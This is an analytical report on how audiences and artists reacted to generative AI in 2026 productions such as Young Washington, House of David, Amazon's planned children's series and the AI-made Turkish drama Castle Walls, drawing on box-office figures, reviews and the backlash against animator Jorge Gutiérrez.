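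The military historian Alexander Burns had already examined early clips of the battle of Fort Necessity. He pointed to a left-handed musket, a soldier whose clothes seemed to be partly from 1050 and partly from 1750, and a weapon fired by a percussion cap, which came into use decades after the battle. Mixing periods is a typical mistake for an image generator trained on pictures of many wars. But a left-handed musket can also appear when an editor mirrors a shot, and costume departments make mistakes too. Erwin said that some people had confused AI with traditional effects. Orndorf's uncertainty makes that believable, although it doesn't show that the shots Kojder disliked were made without AI.

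Some viewers hadn't chosen to see the film, because AMC, a cinema chain, showed it at one of its mystery screenings, where people buy tickets without knowing the title. One viewer stayed for the credits to check for AI and posted what appeared to be a photograph of them, listing an AI producer, four AI artists and someone responsible for "AI Utility". D'Silva described five AI artists and a producer, which is also six people.

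### What the box office can show

The controversy didn't keep audiences away on the first weekend. The film finished third, taking an estimated $20.8 million in about 2,700 cinemas, according to 99.5 The Word's *‘Young Washington’ Shocks Hollywood with Top 3 Finish*. Its average of $7,721 per cinema nearly matched that of *Toy Story 5*. Angel, the distributor, said in *America Has a New Favorite* (2026) that this was its largest three-day opening for a live-action film.

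Ticket sales then fell by 69 per cent, to $6.4 million, on the film's second weekend, Fortune (2026) reported. Poor word of mouth could explain the drop, but so could the holiday opening, because the film is about George Washington and opened on the weekend of the country's 250th anniversary. *Supergirl*, which had no such holiday boost, fell by 74 per cent on its second weekend, according to Fortune.

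After seven weeks the film had made $47,016,585 in America, according to The Numbers, and was down to 94 cinemas. Angel said the opening had beaten industry expectations, but a forecast in early June had put the first weekend at $28 million and the whole run at $105 million. Cinemas usually keep around half of ticket sales, so the film would have needed a fairly small budget to make money from American cinemas alone. Its makers were confident enough to start work on a sequel, *1776*, which is unrelated to *On This Day… 1776*, the AI-made shorts that Aronofsky backed.

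The box office is better evidence of acceptance than the audience for *House of David*, because people had to buy a ticket and some would have read about the AI first. It still doesn't show how many people stayed away because of the AI.

### The AI Studio's animated series

Amazon announced its GenAI Creators' Fund on 27 May 2026, at the Los Angeles conference where it also introduced Project Nara. The fund gives film-makers money and access to Nara in return for their feedback. According to Masunaga, the teams testing the tools had eight weeks to make an animated short, and Amazon picked three to become series. Some of the crews had more than 100 people, about as many as Erwin had for *Moses*.

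All three series were for children, creativetechorbit reported. BuzzFeed Studios was making *Cupcake & Friends*, about a sleepover. *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, from Albie Hecht of the children's media company pocket.watch, followed a young K-pop band through space. Jorge Gutiérrez, an Emmy-winning animator who directed the film *The Book of Life*, created *Punky Duck*, which had alien invasions and giant monsters in Los Angeles.

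Two days later, Gutiérrez announced on social media that he would not make the series and apologised to the people he had upset. GeekTyrant's *Animator Jorge Gutiérrez Quickly Killed His Own Amazon Show After Death Threats* summarises a later interview in which he said he had accepted Amazon's offer to make sure artists had "a seat at the table" as studios adopted AI. Many fellow artists thought he had changed sides. People sent death threats to him and his wife and published their home address. He spent Thursday listening to the criticism and "pulled the plug" on Friday morning.

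Amazon told Gutiérrez to do whatever was best for his family, and said publicly that it respected his decision and remained excited about the fund. He predicted that artists would now have no part in decisions about AI, because those who tried were "crucified".

Viewers had never seen an episode of *Punky Duck*, so the backlash can't have been a reaction to one. It shows a different risk of using AI, that well-known artists may refuse to be associated with the work. This is a problem for Cheng, because his case for the AI Studio depends on experienced people using the tools.

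*Cupcake & Friends* and *Love, Diana Music Hunters* don't appear to have premiered by early December 2026. As of May, Amazon had not announced release dates for either. Six months is a short time in ordinary animation, where a series often takes more than a year, so the wait doesn't mean either is in trouble. But Amazon claims speed as one of AI's main benefits, and a short made in eight weeks is weak evidence of how long a season takes, because a season has to keep the same characters looking right for hours.

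### *Castle Walls*, which Amazon did not make

Prime Video released a fully AI-generated Turkish drama, *Castle Walls*, worldwide on 12 August 2026. AI Yapım made the series, which is set around the legendary mountain fortress of Alamut. The company is a subsidiary of Ay Yapım, the Turkish producer of *Endless Love* and other successful dramas. GamesBeat's *Amazon draws on Assassin’s Creed lore* called the programme Amazon's "first fully AI-generated television series", and Barmack (2026), in *Amazon Has TV’s First Fully AI-Made Series. There’s No Going Back*, used similar words. Both headlines present the series as Amazon's. The articles name the Turkish producer further down, but neither mentions the AI Studio or Nara.

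The makers used their own video generator, AYDNA, and said they had trained it only on programmes that Ay Yapım had the rights to use. Human writers wrote the script, artists drew the characters and settings by hand before the software generated anything, and voice actors recorded every language version. TodoTV News (2026) quoted the company's statement that the "acting performances are not AI-generated", which presumably refers to the voices, since the people on screen are generated.

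About two years of AI development separate the two episodes. The team built the first one shot by shot with inpainting, in which software fills in only a chosen part of a picture. For the second, they added newer generative tools. The company doesn't say who made them, so its promise about licensed training material, which clearly covers AYDNA, may not cover everything in the second episode.

The whole series lasts half an hour. It shows that Amazon is willing to distribute a drama with no filmed actors. Barmack reports that Amazon has also acquired an AI-generated film based on Ay Yapım's crime series *Çukur*. There don't seem to be any public viewing figures for the series, so it isn't evidence that viewers want such dramas.

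### Why the reactions differed

| Production | People on screen | Use of generative AI | Response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *House of David*, season 2 | Real actors, with some generated crowds | 350 to 400 shots | Few reviews; little comment on AI |
| *The Old Stories: Moses* | Real leads, with many generated crowds | Most settings, miracles and crowds | Mixed reviews; complaints about obvious AI |
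| *Young Washington* | Real actors, with some generated or altered soldiers | About 100 shots | 61 per cent on Rotten Tomatoes; $47 million in American cinemas |
| *Punky Duck* | Animated characters | Planned with Amazon's tools | Creator withdrew after two days |
| *Castle Walls* | Generated characters with human voices | All the pictures | No known viewing figures |

Real actors help, but *Moses* had an Oscar winner in the lead and still disappointed two of its three reviewers. The generated people's role in the story seems to matter more. In *House of David*, they mostly fill a hillside behind David. Viewers don't need to care about any one of them, so a distant soldier can be slightly wrong without hurting the story. In the last episode of *Moses*, they are the people God is saving, so a frightened family at the edge of the sea has to seem human.

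Holmes's two reviews support this explanation, since the same critic judged two productions by the same director, but they don't prove it. He discussed the AI at length in his review of *Moses* and didn't mention it in his review of the battle, so he may have looked for it in *Moses* because he knew about it.

The amount of AI doesn't explain the complaints about *Young Washington*. If the film runs for about two hours, it has an AI shot every 72 seconds on average. The second season of *House of David* had one every 65 to 74 seconds, assuming it was as long as the first. The film's errors may have been worse, or easier to see on a cinema screen. Its wide release also brought in more critics from outside the Christian press, and military historians know what an 18th-century musket looks like, whereas a Philistine's appearance is harder to check. *House of David* may therefore have drawn fewer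 complaints partly because of who watched it.

*Punky Duck* is best compared with the other two series from the fund. Amazon announced all three together, and all were children's cartoons made with the same tools, but only Gutiérrez withdrew. He was also the only one with a personal reputation among animators, many of whom see AI as a direct threat to their work. The other two series came from companies, BuzzFeed and pocket.watch, which can withstand public criticism more easily than a man whose home address is online. Using AI in animation may also have drawn more criticism than using it in live action, because AI can take over the drawing and movement that animators regard as their art, while Erwin can point to actors he filmed.

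Being open about AI didn't protect Gutiérrez or Erwin. Gutiérrez promoted it on stage and lost his series within two days. Erwin discussed *Moses* in detail just before its release, and Holmes used Erwin's own rule about actors against him. With *Young Washington*, viewers were pointing out shots they suspected were AI three weeks before Erwin explained them to Variety, and the credits confirmed that the film had used AI.
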